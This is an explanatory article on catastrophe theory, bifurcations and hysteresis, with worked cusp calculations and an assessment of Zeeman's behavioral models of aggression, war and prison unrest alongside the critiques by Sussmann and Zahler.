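# Catastrophe theory, bifurcations and hysteresis as models of abrupt behavioral change

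## How a smooth change can produce a sudden jump

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics about systems in which a gradual change in conditions causes an abrupt change of state. It belongs to the wider study of bifurcations, the values of a condition at which a system gains or loses stable states. "Catastrophe" here means a sudden jump, which may be harmless. The French mathematician René Thom invented the theory in the 1960s and set out its philosophy in a 1972 book, *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman was its main promoter and, according to Robbin's *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market* (2013), coined its name. Zeeman's models of aggression, war and prison unrest made the theory famous in the 1970s and drew heavy criticism.

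Some jumps reverse as soon as the old conditions return, but others do not. This delay in reversing is called hysteresis, from a Greek term for lagging behind. Household thermostats are designed to have it. If a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, then at 19 degrees the heating is on if the temperature has been rising from 18 and off if it has been falling from 20.

### A ball in a landscape

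The state variable, x, is a single number that describes a system at any moment, such as how far a beam has bent or how aggressive an animal is. A control parameter is an outside condition, such as the load on the beam, that changes slowly and affects which states are stable. The potential, V(x), assigns a height to every possible state. Its graph can be pictured as a landscape of hills and valleys, with the system's state as a ball that rolls downhill and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley.

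The ball has no inertia, so it doesn't overshoot and climb part of the far slope as a real ball would. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, defines the potential by the rule dx/dt = −dV/dx, so the state moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope and stops where the slope is zero, which is called an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable at the bottom of a valley, where small disturbances die out, and unstable on a hilltop, where the slightest push sends the ball away.

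Changing a control parameter reshapes the ground under the ball. Usually the valley moves a little and the ball moves with it. But a valley can also grow shallower until it disappears, and the ball then rolls to a lower valley, even if the last change in the parameter was small.

### The cusp, worked through

The standard example has two control parameters, a and b, and the potential

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax.

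The slope of the potential is x³ − bx − a, so the equilibria are the solutions of x³ − bx − a = 0. Apart from borderline cases, this equation has either one real solution or three. With one solution, the potential has a single valley, and with three, it has two valleys with a hill between them.

A valley and the hill merge at the border between these cases, where the slope and its rate of change are both zero. The second condition, 3x² − b = 0, gives x = ±√(b/3). Substituting these values into the equation for the equilibria gives a = ±2(b/3)^(3/2), or 27a² = 4b³. Two valleys exist where 27a² is less than 4b³. With a plotted horizontally and b vertically, the border consists of two curves that meet in a sharp point at a = 0, b = 0. Geometers call such a point a cusp, which gives the whole pattern its name.

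Raising *a* tilts the landscape to the right, while *b* determines whether there can be a hill in the middle. In his April 1976 *Scientific American* article "Catastrophe Theory", Zeeman calls a parameter that acts like *a* the normal factor and one that acts like *b* the splitting factor.

With b fixed at 3, the borders lie at a = −2 and a = 2. At a = −3 there is only one valley, and the ball rests in it at about x = −2.10. Suppose a then rises slowly. At a = −2 a second valley starts to open on the right, but the ball stays in the left one. At a = 0 the valleys are equally deep. At a = 1 the right-hand valley is far deeper (V is about −4.06 at its bottom, against −0.61 on the left), but the ball still rests at about x = −1.53, because a hill rising about 0.78 above it blocks the way. At a = 2 the equation becomes (x + 1)²(x − 2) = 0. The left-hand valley has merged with the hill at x =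 −1 and vanished, so the ball rolls to x = 2.

If a is lowered again, the ball does not go back at a = 2, because the right-hand valley is still there. That valley remains through a = 1, 0 and −1, and disappears only at a = −2, where the equation is (x − 1)²(x + 2) = 0. The ball then drops from x = 1 to x = −2.

| a (with b = 3) | x while a rises | x while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
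| −2 | −2 | jumps from 1 to −2 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | jumps from −1 to 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

Between the two borders, then, the value of a does not determine the value of x. The system has two stable states under the same conditions, which is called bistability.

When b is 0 or below, there is no jump or hysteresis, because x³ − bx rises steadily with x and every value of a has exactly one equilibrium. At b = −3, x climbs smoothly from −1 to 1 as a goes from −4 to 4, and it retraces the same values on the way down. At b = 0, the curve of x against a is vertical at a = 0, but x still doesn't jump. A steep response in data is therefore weak evidence for a fold or a cusp.

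Changing the second parameter as well makes it possible to avoid the jump. Suppose the ball lies at −1.73, with a = 0 and b = 3. Lowering b to −1 merges the two valleys into one, and the ball slides to 0. Raising a to 1, then returning b to 3, and finally returning a to 0 moves the ball smoothly to 1.73. Zeeman points out that a liquid can likewise become a gas without boiling if its temperature and pressure follow a path around the critical point.

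Zeeman also built a toy that behaves like the formula. A cardboard disk turns on a pin, and two rubber bands are tied to one point near its rim. One band runs to a fixed point on the board, and the experimenter moves the free end of the other by hand. The state is the angle of the disk, the two controls are the coordinates of that free end, and the potential is the energy in the stretched bands. As the hand crosses the cusp, the disk does not jump at the first border but swings round suddenly at the second. When the hand moves back, the disk does not jump at that second border but swings at the first.

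### When does the ball leave its valley?

The table rests on the delay convention, the assumption that the ball stays in its valley until the valley disappears. Diener and Poston, in *On the Perfect Delay Convention or the Revolt of the Slaved Variables*, start from a potential that changes slowly and a state whose distance from a minimum would shrink exponentially if the potential were fixed. A ball that moves this way reacts only to the ground immediately around it, so the depth of a valley beyond the hill has no effect on it.

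The Maxwell convention assumes instead that the system always sits in the deepest valley. In the worked example, the left-hand valley is deeper when a is negative and the right-hand one is deeper when a is positive. The ball therefore jumps from −1.73 to 1.73 as a rises through 0, and jumps back as a falls through 0. The jump is slightly bigger than under the delay convention (3.46 instead of 3), but there is no hysteresis. The formula, valleys and borders are the same under both conventions, so a sudden jump in behavior does not show that the behavior will resist being brought back.

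Water can change phase either at its usual temperature or late. Zeeman notes that at a given pressure it ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature, as the Maxwell convention requires, and he attributes this to the model being statistical, an average over very many particles. With care, though, a liquid can be heated well past its boiling point, or a vapor cooled below its dew point, before it changes. Magnets are a familiar example of this delay. *Bifurcations*, a set of physics lecture notes from UC San Diego, analyzes the same cusp in different notation and follows a magnet as the outside field rises slowly from strongly negative to strongly positive. The deepest valley changes sides when the field passes zero, but the magnetization stays in the old valley until that valley vanishes.

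Which convention fits a real system depends largely on the strength of random disturbances relative to the height of the hill, and on how long one waits. With b = 3, the hill facing a ball in the left-hand valley is 2.25 high at a = 0 and 0.78 high at a = 1, and it disappears at a = 2. Weak disturbances will leave the ball in that valley until shortly before the hill disappears. Strong disturbances, or weak ones acting over a very long time, will carry it across much earlier, and the settled behavior then looks more like Maxwell's. Hysteresis in a noisy system therefore depends partly on the time scale, and a loop that persists over a week could disappear over a year.

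### Folds and pitchforks

At each border of the cusp, a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and vanish. This event is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Its simplest formula is dx/dt = r + x², with a single control parameter r. When r is below 0, there is a stable equilibrium at −√(−r) and an unstable one at +√(−r). They meet at r = 0, and there is no equilibrium when r is above 0.

The worked example contains this formula. If x = −1 + u and a = 2 + r, so that u and r measure distances from the border, the rule of motion becomes du/dt = r + 3u² − u³. For small u the cubic term hardly matters, leaving the fold. Rothman shows that this is general, because when two equilibria merge, the curve of dx/dt against x just touches zero, and any ordinary smooth curve looks like a parabola near the point where it touches a line.

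The fold forces the system out of its stable state, and the rest of the landscape determines where it goes. An example from UC San Diego uses an imaginary animal, the bletch, which breeds only in the company of other bletches. Under harvesting at rate ν, its numbers n follow dn/dt = −νn + n² − n³. As ν rises from 0 to 1/4, the stable population shrinks from 1 to 1/2. Just past 1/4, it collapses to zero, the only remaining stable state.

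A pitchfork bifurcation arises in systems with an exact left-right symmetry, such as a straight beam that can buckle to either side when compressed end-on. It comes in two versions, only one of which produces a sudden jump.

The supercritical pitchfork, dx/dt = rx − x³, has a true bifurcation but no jump. It is the cusp with a held at exactly 0 and r in the role of b. The ball rests at x = 0 until r rises above 0, when that point becomes a hilltop and two new valleys appear at x = ±√r. The valleys start close to the center (only 0.1 away at r = 0.01), so the ball moves away gradually as r rises and returns gradually as r falls.

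In the subcritical pitchfork, dx/dt = rx + x³ − x⁵, the cubic term drives the state away from zero and the fifth-power term limits how far it goes. As r rises, the state stays at 0 until r reaches 0, then jumps to 1 or −1. When r falls again, the state stays on the outer branch until r = −0.25, where that branch ends in a fold about 0.71 from the center, and the state drops back to 0. Rothman reports that engineers call the supercritical pitchfork "soft" or "safe" and the subcritical one "hard" or "dangerous." Under the Maxwell convention, the subcritical pitchfork has no hysteresis loop, because the state jumps in both directions at r = −3/16, where the valleys are equally deep.

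As either pitchfork approaches its bifurcation, the state stays at 0 and recovers more and more slowly from small pushes. An observer cannot tell from this slowing alone whether the state will then move away from 0 gradually or jump.

### Hysteresis and what resembles it

Hysteresis means that the state a system settles into at a given value of the control parameter depends on its history, so the system follows a different path when the parameter rises than when it falls. To show hysteresis, a researcher has to raise the parameter and lower it again, let the system settle at each value, and find two different settled states at the same value. Several other things can produce a similar pattern.

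A slow response can also produce a loop. When b = −3, the landscape has a single valley, and if a is swept rapidly up and down, the ball trails behind the valley as it moves. At a = 0 the ball is still to the left of center on the way up and still to the right on the way down, so a plot of x against a shows a loop. This loop appears because the sweep is fast. By Rothman's formula, the time a system needs to recover from a small push is 1 divided by the steepness of dx/dt at the equilibrium, which is 1/3 of a time unit at x = 0. A sweep that lasts hundreds of recovery times leaves almost no loop. With b = 3 a slower sweep also narrows the loop, but the narrowing stops once the jumps lie at a = −2 and a = 2.

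Recovery slows down near a fold. In the worked example, the recovery time is about 0.25 when the ball lies at −1.53, about 1.6 at −1.1, and about 17 at −1.01. Someone who waits the same time at every step will therefore wait too briefly near the fold and place the jump too late.

Path dependence is broader than hysteresis and covers any effect of history on the outcome. If a stays at 0 while b rises from −1 to 3, the single valley splits in two, and a nudge too small to notice decides whether the ball ends at 1.73 or −1.73. Zeeman called this divergence. The outcome depends on history, but if b comes back down, the ball returns to 0 along the same route, so there is no hysteresis in b. Another kind of path dependence arises when a condition that nobody was tracking changes the landscape along the way and does not change back. The return path then differs from the outward one simply because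 the conditions differ.

A change is irreversible if no value of the parameter brings the old state back, whereas with hysteresis the old state returns at a different value. The bletch population is an obvious case, since once it reaches zero it stays there however little anyone harvests. A less obvious case occurs in the cusp when the ball starts in the left-hand valley with a = 1 and b = 3, at x = −1.53, and b is lowered. At b = 1.89 the valley vanishes and the ball moves from −0.79 to 1.59. Raising b to 3 again moves it to 1.88, and from there no change in b will return it to the left. Lowering a below −2 while b is 3 would return it at once. The same system is therefore hysteretic in a and, from this starting point, irreversible in b, so a claim that a change "cannot be reversed" is incomplete unless it names the parameter. Usage varies, and UC San Diego applies "irreversible" to the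 range inside an ordinary hysteresis loop.

Zeeman lists five properties of the cusp: two modes of behavior, sudden jumps between them, a middle range that the system never occupies, hysteresis, and divergence. He advises looking for the others when one turns up, and treating a process that has more than one as a candidate for a cusp model. This is a reasonable way to find candidates but a weak test, since boiling water has the first three properties and ordinarily no hysteresis.

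### What Thom proved

Thom's theorem gives the cusp formula a special standing among the many formulas one could choose. The paper *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine* (1973) states the theorem in words, and the theorem's conditions are as important as its conclusion.

The theorem requires the state to settle at a local minimum of some function, called the potential, quickly enough that one can ignore the time this takes. There may be at most four control parameters. The family of potentials must also be generic, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the family does not change the type of discontinuity. The paper compares the exceptions to a pin balanced on its point, which is possible in principle but safe to ignore. The supercritical pitchfork is such an exception if r is the only control, because it requires a to be exactly 0. With a at 0.01, the ball follows a single valley smoothly to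 the right while a separate valley opens through a fold on the left.

Under these conditions, discontinuities can occur in only seven ways. Each comes from a potential with an unusually flat spot, together with the small terms that can disturb it. e-MATH's *The Catastrophe Machine* describes the fold as x³ plus a linear term, and the cusp as x⁴ plus a linear and a quadratic term. Zeeman's list of all seven follows.

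| Name | Controls | State variables | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 − ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 − dx⁴/4 |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + ax + by + cxy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + ax + by + cx² + cy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax + by + cx² + dy² |

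The number of controls is strictly limited, but the system may have any number of state variables. Robbin states that with two controls, a typical potential near an equilibrium is equivalent to an ordinary valley, hill or saddle, to a fold, or to a cusp. The state variables beyond the first contribute only squared terms, which have no part in the jump. A typical system with a thousand interacting parts and two controls is therefore no more complicated near a singular point than the worked example.

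However, the theorem is local: it holds only in some neighborhood of the singular point, and it does not give the size of that neighborhood. Near the tip of the cusp, the two valleys are close together and the jumps are small, so a jump between two very different kinds of behavior may well fall outside the region the theorem covers. *Catastrophe Theory* (Johnson and Lacher, 1983), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, includes an overview by the mathematician Ian Stewart, who counted extending the local theories to global ones among the important unsolved problems.

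Two potentials are equivalent if a smooth change of coordinates turns one into the other, apart from an added term that depends only on the controls. Because this change can stretch and bend the axes, the formula's a and b may be nonlinear combinations of the measured quantities, and the numbers in the worked example, such as the jumps at −2 and 2, apply only to the formula. A researcher with good grounds to expect a cusp still does not know where the thresholds are or how wide the hysteresis loop is.

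Zeeman's 1976 summary went further. He wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". That is true only when the theory's conditions are met. A system that settles into a repeating cycle does not meet them, because it never comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. Zeeman conceded in the same article that brain rhythms are of this type and that the rules for jumps between cycles were not yet known.

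The explanation therefore depends on whether there is a potential and how anyone knows it. According to Stewart's overview, physicists deduce catastrophes from equations they already have, whereas in the social and biological sciences, with some exceptions such as population dynamics and game theory, the modeler observes what looks like a jump and proposes a catastrophe as a hypothesis.

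## Zeeman's models of aggression, war and prison unrest, and their critics

In the 1970s Zeeman proposed the cusp as a hypothesis about aggression in dogs, war and prison riots. The three models were not equally well supported, and the critics' objections are stronger against some than others.

### A dog torn between rage and fear

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued that two conflicting drives, rage and fear, govern a dog's aggression, and that both show in its face. An angry dog opens its mouth and bares its teeth, and a frightened one flattens its ears. Zeeman used rage and fear as his control parameters and the dog's behavior as his state variable, on a scale from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack.

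An enraged dog that feels no fear will probably attack, and a frightened dog that feels no rage will probably flee. Zeeman held that a dog that feels both will either attack or flee, and that it is least likely to do nothing in particular, as it would if the two emotions cancelled out. From these tendencies he inferred the whole cusp surface. The excess of rage over fear acts as the normal factor a, and the sum of the two acts as the splitting factor b.

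Zeeman gave no numbers, but the equation x³ − bx − a = 0 can illustrate his model numerically. Let a = R − F and b = R + F − 3, where R is rage and F is fear in arbitrary units, and let positive x stand for aggression and negative x for submission. With rage at 2 and no fear, the dog rests at x = 1. It stays there as fear rises, because fear lowers a and raises b by the same amount, and these changes cancel at x = 1. When fear reaches 4, the aggressive state ceases to be stable and the dog jumps to x = −2. If fear then subsides, the dog stays submissive until fear falls to 1.75.

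| Fear (rage held at 2) | x while fear rises | x while fear falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.75 | 1 | jumps from −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.62 |
| 4 | jumps from 1 to −2 | −2 |
| 5 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

Zeeman called the drop at 4 a flight catastrophe. The opposite jump, an attack catastrophe, happens when someone keeps provoking a frightened dog. He applied the same model to human quarrels. As anger and fear grow, rational discussion gives way to a choice between invective and apology, and finally between fury and tears. He advised stating one's case and leaving, so that the other person can calm down.

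Zeeman also applied the surface to reef fish that defend a nest, with the invader's size and the distance from the nest as controls. A fish fleeing a larger invader turns to fight at a "defense" perimeter close to the nest, while a fish chasing an invader away keeps going until an "attack" perimeter farther out. This is the most testable claim in the article, since an observer can compare the two distances. In support, Zeeman cites the observation that in mating pairs the partner nearer the nest defends it more vigorously. But this would also be true if willingness to fight faded smoothly with distance, so it is little evidence for a gap between the perimeters.

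No one had measured thresholds for the dog. The only evidence was Lorenz's faces, which give a way of scoring the two emotions. Zeeman acknowledged this, calling the model phenomenological and writing that it had recast the question of why a dog behaves as it does without answering it.

The potential in the dog model is a likelihood curve turned upside down, so the most likely behaviors are valleys. If a dog always did the most likely thing, it would always be in the deepest valley, which is the Maxwell convention. In the example, it would flee when fear rose past 2 and turn back when fear fell past 2, so there would be no hysteresis. Zeeman's predictions need the delay convention, and two peaks in a likelihood curve do not justify it. He suggested that networks of neurons in the brain might hold a mood steady and return to it after a disturbance, but he called this mechanism hypothetical.

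### A nation between threat and cost

Isnard and Zeeman proposed the war model as one of several "modest examples" that might interest social scientists in the theory. The state variable is a nation's policy, which ranges from full-scale attack through blockade, neutrality and appeasement to surrender. The control variables are threat and cost. When both are high, public opinion splits into hawks, who want to attack, and doves, who want to give in. The government keeps adjusting its policy to gain support.

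That last assumption justifies using a potential in the war model, a justification the dog model lacks. If support for a policy depends on how many people favor it, the potential is the negative of support, and the government moves toward the nearest peak in support.

In Zeeman's *Scientific American* account, a threatened nation may make repeated concessions and then suddenly declare war. A nation at war may keep escalating as costs mount and then suddenly surrender. Negotiation lies in the middle range that the system never occupies.

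How far opinion must shift before this nation changes policy depends on the delay convention. Suppose that opinion consists of two bell curves of equal width, with the average hawk three standard deviations from the average dove, and that support for a policy is proportional to the number of people who favor exactly that policy. The government starts out appeasing, and the share of hawks grows. If it only compares its policy with slightly different ones, it goes on appeasing until about 81 percent of the public are hawks, when the dove peak disappears. If the share of hawks then shrinks, it stays at war until that share has fallen to about 19 percent. With the two groups four standard deviations apart, it would go on appeasing until almost 99 percent were hawks. A government that compared every possible policy would switch at 50 percent in both directions, and so would a country in which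 an opposition party could win an election by offering the opposite policy. Whether the model has hysteresis therefore depends on whether anyone in politics can propose a large change at once.

Zeeman matched his war model to history only in general terms, giving no scale for threat or cost and naming no war. He saw hysteresis in the delays before nations declare war or surrender, but he did not show that they enter and leave war at different levels of threat and cost, and governments are slow for many reasons. He saw divergence when two equally strong nations with similar public opinion respond differently to a conflict. Without a measure of how similar they were at the start, almost any two nations that behave differently would fit.

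Zeeman used a second model, the butterfly catastrophe, for wars that end in compromise. It has four controls and can have a third stable state between the other two, which he interpreted as a body of opinion in favor of negotiation. In the war example he held the two extra controls constant and did not say what they were. A modeler can thus use the cusp for a war without compromise and the butterfly for a war with one, so no outcome will count as evidence against the two models together. Zeeman was more specific about anorexia, where the butterfly's four controls were hunger, abnormal attitudes to food, loss of self-control and reassurance, and he suggested weight loss as a measure of self-control.

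### Gartree prison

The prison model is the only one of the three that was presented with data. Zeeman and several colleagues described it in *A model for prison disturbances* (1975), a report for the Directorate of Psychological Services in London. The London Mathematical Society's *Sir Christopher Zeeman Archive* lists a 1977 version in the *British Journal of Criminology*, co-authored with C. S. Hall, P. J. Harrison, G. H. Marriage and P. H. Shapland.

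The state variable is the level of disorder in the prison. Tension among the prisoners is the normal factor, and their alienation is the splitting factor. When alienation is low, disorder rises and falls smoothly with tension. When it is high, the prison stays quiet as tension grows until the quiet state disappears and a riot breaks out. Tension must then fall well below the level that set off the riot before order returns. According to the model, a governor could prevent a riot by lowering either tension or alienation.

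The data came from Gartree, an English high-security prison, in 1972. According to Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, the team measured alienation as punishment plus segregation, and tension as the sum of sickness, applications to see the governor and welfare visits. They plotted the points and read two cusp surfaces into the scatter.

The events of that year were more complicated than the diagram. On 27 November 1972 the Home Secretary, Robert Carr, told Parliament that thirteen prisoners had tried to escape the previous day, and that five of them got through the perimeter fences before staff caught them (Hansard, 1972). At about the same time three fires started. Violence broke out in one wing and spread to a second later in the evening. According to a written answer in Hansard that December, eighteen officers and five prisoners were injured.

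An escape attempt is a large shock from outside the model. In the landscape picture, it could push the prison over the hill into disorder well before the quiet valley disappeared, so the tension recorded that week would not mark the edge of the cusp. The riot's spread from one wing to another is also hard to describe with a single state variable, since for part of the evening only one of them was rioting.

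### The critics

Héctor Sussmann, a mathematician at Rutgers University, published *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* in 1976, confining it to politics, sociology and economics. He declared a bias toward a "neo-positivist, Popperian" view of science, which requires a theory to make claims that observation could refute, and for that reason he left out nearly all of Thom's own applied work.

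Sussmann then wrote a longer critique with Raphael Zahler, which circulated as a preprint from February 1977. That year the journalist Gina Kolata, who had interviewed many experts, brought the dispute to a wide scientific audience with an article in *Science*, "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes". Zahler and Sussmann followed with an article in *Nature*, and in 1978 with a hundred-page paper in *Synthese*. A short version, *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978), used the war model as its example. They found the hypotheses in such models ambiguous or far-fetched and the theory unhelpful both qualitatively and quantitatively.

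### Is there a potential?

Thom's theorem requires a potential, and for most of the behavioral models nobody had shown that one existed. The simplest form of this objection fails for any model with a single state variable that obeys dx/dt = f(x), because minus the integral of f is then always a potential.

The model's weak point is its assumption that one state variable is enough. With two state variables, where dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y), a potential exists only if ∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x, which means that y must affect x exactly as x affects y. If rage drives a dog to attack and attacking relieves its rage, the two effects have opposite signs, so there is no potential, and the dog may cycle between outbursts and calm. Zeeman avoided this problem by treating rage as a control parameter that changes from outside, which is reasonable during a few seconds of a fight but less so over an afternoon.

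Rosser thinks the need for a potential function is a serious problem for many economic models too. He reports the economist Hans-Walter Lorenz's suggestion that a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls steadily as a system approaches its resting state, might do instead, though nobody can generally show that a purely qualitative model has one.

This objection damages the dog model, where the potential is a guess about the brain. It damages the war model much less, because one can at least argue about whether governments really move toward the nearest peak of opinion. It does not damage the theory itself, which includes the condition explicitly.

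### A local theorem and a global picture

Thom's theorem applies only near the cusp point, but the war model covers policies ranging from full-scale attack to surrender. Near that point, the model's two possible policies would differ only slightly, for instance in the tone of a diplomatic note. The large jumps that made the model interesting occur too far away for the theorem to guarantee them.

Zeeman's own toy illustrates the danger of extending a local model too far. If the experimenter marks every position of the hand at which the disk can jump, the marks form a diamond with four cusps. Inside the cusps nearest to and farthest from the disk, there are two stable positions. At the two side cusps the energy landscape is upside down, with one valley between two hills, so the disk stays where it is. Someone who studied only the nearest cusp and assumed the others were the same would be wrong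 about the sides. This mistake is easy to discover with the toy, because the stretch of the rubber bands determines the energy at every position, but nobody has a corresponding function for a nation.

Sussmann and Zahler went further, arguing, by Rosser's account, that because one can fit some surface to any set of points, a local estimate can never confirm a global form. Rosser answers that this would rule out confidence tests for every nonlinear statistical model, and he seems right. The objection does show that Thom's theorem cannot guarantee that a global model is true. A particular model, such as a cusp over the full range of war policy, could still be true, but the support would have to come from data about wars.

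### Thresholds without numbers

In the worked example the dog flees at a fear of 4 and turns back at 1.75. These figures depend on setting a equal to rage minus fear and b equal to rage plus fear minus 3, a choice the theorem does not determine. They also depend on the scale used to measure fear. If an observer's score for flattened ears were the square of the fear value, the same dog would flee at a score of 16 and turn back at about 3.1.

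Any such stretching of the fear axis preserves the order of the thresholds, since the dog still turns back at a lower level of fear than the one at which it ran. The prediction about the reef fish concerns this order, and it is a real prediction. However, it depends on which way the cusp points. If fear were a pure splitting factor, raising it would never make an attacking dog run away. The theorem does not determine the cusp's direction, so Zeeman had to assume it.

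Thom's theorem lists the possible kinds of jump, so Sussmann and Zahler overstate the case when they call it "inherently uninformative for applications". But their criticism does apply to the theory itself, because even a careful modeler cannot derive a threshold from the theorem alone. Numerical values have to come from equations for the particular system or from measurement.

### Measurement at Gartree

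Zeeman's models of dog aggression and war included no measurements to criticize, but his model of unrest at Gartree prison did. Critics called its variables arbitrary and its statistics improper. Rosser, who defends much else, agrees that most of this criticism is valid.

The measure of alienation is the weakest part. Staff impose punishment and segregation, often in response to disorder, so the control parameter partly measures the disorder it is supposed to explain. The measure of tension adds sick prisoners to welfare visits with equal weight, and an outbreak of influenza would raise it. If the modelers are free to choose the position, tilt and width of a cusp, they can also draw one whose edges pass close to many incidents in any scatter of points. A fair test would have fixed the cusp on one stretch of data and then checked whether it predicted disturbances in another better than a smooth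 curve with as many adjustable parameters.

These faults don't count against catastrophe theory, since a linear model with the same variables would share them. Researchers later developed statistical methods for fitting cusp models and comparing them with smooth alternatives, and applied these methods mostly to laboratory data.

### Does the model only restate the jump?

Sussmann and Zahler's most general charge was that the catastrophes in these models merely restate the fact that discontinuities exist. The war model is open to this charge because it starts from the observation that opinion under high threat and high cost has two peaks, represents this with a two-sheeted surface, and predicts that policy will jump from one sheet to the other. Zeeman says that he deduces the shape of the entire surface in the dog model from the fact that the dog's behavior is bimodal.

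The cusp adds two predictions to that starting point that do not follow from two peaks of opinion alone. The jump from one policy to the other should come at a different point from the jump back, and a nation could change policy without a jump if threat and cost first fell and then rose again in different proportions. These claims can be tested and could turn out false, but nobody tested them for the war model, and Zeeman's own examples of hysteresis and divergence are too loose to count as tests. The charge is therefore fair to the model as he left it, but does not apply to cusp models in general.

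They also claimed that better and simpler mathematical tools exist, and the calculation about hawks and doves supports this. It uses two bell curves and some calculus, without Thom's theorem, to derive the two thresholds, the hysteresis loop and the condition under which the loop disappears. It requires an explicit assumption about what voters want and how governments respond, which a modeler can leave out when using the cusp surface.

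### Beams, ships and caustics

The same mathematics did well in physics, where modelers could write the potential down. The simplest version of a buckling beam is an upright rod of length L on a hinge, with a spring of stiffness k that resists tilting. A load P presses down on the top and a small force H pushes it sideways. At an angle θ from the vertical, the energy is

V = kθ²/2 + PL cos θ − HL sin θ.

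For small angles, this energy function has the form of the cusp potential, with b = 6(1 − k/PL) and a = 6H/P. The load is the splitting factor, since two valleys can exist only when PL exceeds k, and the sideways force is the normal factor. If the load is 2 percent above the buckling point and the rod leans to the left, then by the condition 27a² = 4b³ a rightward push of 0.26 percent of the load will make it snap over. At 10 percent above the buckling point, the cusp formula gives 2.6 percent and the full energy function gives 2.9 percent.

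None of these objections holds for the buckling beam. Its energy is the potential, engineers can measure its coordinates, and one can calculate how quickly the local formula becomes inaccurate. Rosser notes that even Zahler and Sussmann accepted uses of this kind. But the beam is weak evidence that catastrophe theory was needed, because Leonhard Euler had already worked on buckling in the 18th century.

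Similarly, gravity and buoyancy determine a ship's energy at every angle of heel, and a capsize is a jump from one energy minimum to another. The London Mathematical Society lists a 1977 paper by Zeeman on ship stability, from the middle of the controversy.

The theory's clearest success was with light caustics, the bright curves that form where a curved surface focuses light, such as the cusp of light on the surface of a cup of coffee. Light takes paths along which the travel time is stationary, so maxima count as much as minima. According to Zeeman, Thom showed that a stationary caustic can have only three kinds of singular point, and the physicist Michael Berry used the umbilic catastrophes to predict new results about caustics and fluid flow, which he then confirmed by experiment. A local theorem suffices here because the question is which shapes the bright curve can take near a singular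 point. Berry was among the scientists who answered the critics in a 1977 letter to *Nature* headed *In support of catastrophe theory*.

### Replies and verdicts

Some defenders accused the critics of carelessness. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, says that letters to *Nature* had pointed out many errors and misquotations in Zahler and Sussmann's article, and that Zahler's reply added new ones. He adds that two earlier papers had already answered their objections to a model of how proteins lose their shape, except for those that depended on misrepresentation. These points bear on whether the critique was fair, but they do not support Zeeman's models of dog aggression, war and prison unrest.

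In 1976 Zeeman wrote that experiments on embryos by J. Cooke and T. Elsdale appeared to confirm some of his predictions in biology. He looked forward to tests in the human sciences over the next decade and said that the method's worth could be judged only then. This was reasonable, but it fits poorly with the same article's claim that the theory could give the inexact sciences a mathematical language.

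Mathematicians mostly distinguished the theorem from the publicity around it. Steve Smale, a leading researcher in dynamical systems, reviewed Zeeman's collected papers and found the claims for the social sciences simplistic. In 1973, before the dispute began, John Guckenheimer had objected that gradient systems, which move downhill on a potential, do not allow time as a control parameter. This undercut one of Zeeman's reasons for stopping at seven catastrophes, that processes in space and time never need more than four controls. Thom answered that a catastrophe can be embedded in a larger system that includes time, though Rosser remarks that it is very difficult to tell in practice when this works. Guckenheimer nonetheless wrote to *Nature* in support of the theory in 1977.

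Vladimir Arnold complained of catastrophe theory's "mysticism" and traced the cusp back to Christiaan Huygens, who studied light caustics in 1654. Arnold had carried the classification of singularities much further than Thom, and he stressed in his book on catastrophe theory that the elementary catastrophes are only a small part of that classification. This refutes Zeeman's claim that a catastrophe must describe every abrupt effect of a smooth cause, but it does not count against using a cusp where the conditions for one hold.

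Thom conceded more than his defenders did. In 1983 he agreed that the complaint about the models' practical inadequacy was essentially well founded, and he valued the theory instead as a way of understanding and classifying analogous situations. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* (Boutot, 1993) similarly granted that the practical results were limited and presented the theory as a modern philosophy of nature. This defense abandons Zeeman's aim of practical prediction, since a classification of analogies cannot be used to predict when a prison riot will occur.

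Rosser argues that economists went too far in rejecting catastrophe theory. His main example is Zeeman's 1974 model of the stock exchange. Its state variable is the rate of change of prices, its normal factor is demand from investors who judge what shares are really worth, and its splitting factor is demand from traders who follow trends, so a market with many trend-followers can crash. Zahler and Sussmann had called the model unscientific because the trend-followers lacked rational expectations, which in economics means that people make no systematic errors in forecasting. That assumption was fashionable in 1977. After the American market fell by 22 percent on 19 October 1987, models that mix informed investors with trend-followers became common, and papers on them increasingly cite Zeeman's. Rosser's case against this objection is convincing, but the part of the model that came back into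 favor is the economic idea of two kinds of trader, and few of the newer models explicitly use catastrophe theory.

Rosser's better evidence comes from models that started from equations. He singles out work on regional trade by Tönu Puu and Martin Beckmann that met all the mathematical conditions, and a 1986 study of trout in the Great Lakes, in which Carl Walters used a fold to work out how to keep catches high without causing the population to collapse. Rosser grants that inappropriate uses were common and the early claims inflated, and asks only that economists keep the theory as one method among several for studying sudden change. By 2003 some economists were using it without the name. Florian Wagener's model of a polluted lake, published that year, relies on a cusp described in Thom's 1972 book, though he doesn't mention catastrophe theory in presenting it.

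## Laboratory tests on finger movements, speed against accuracy, and children's reasoning

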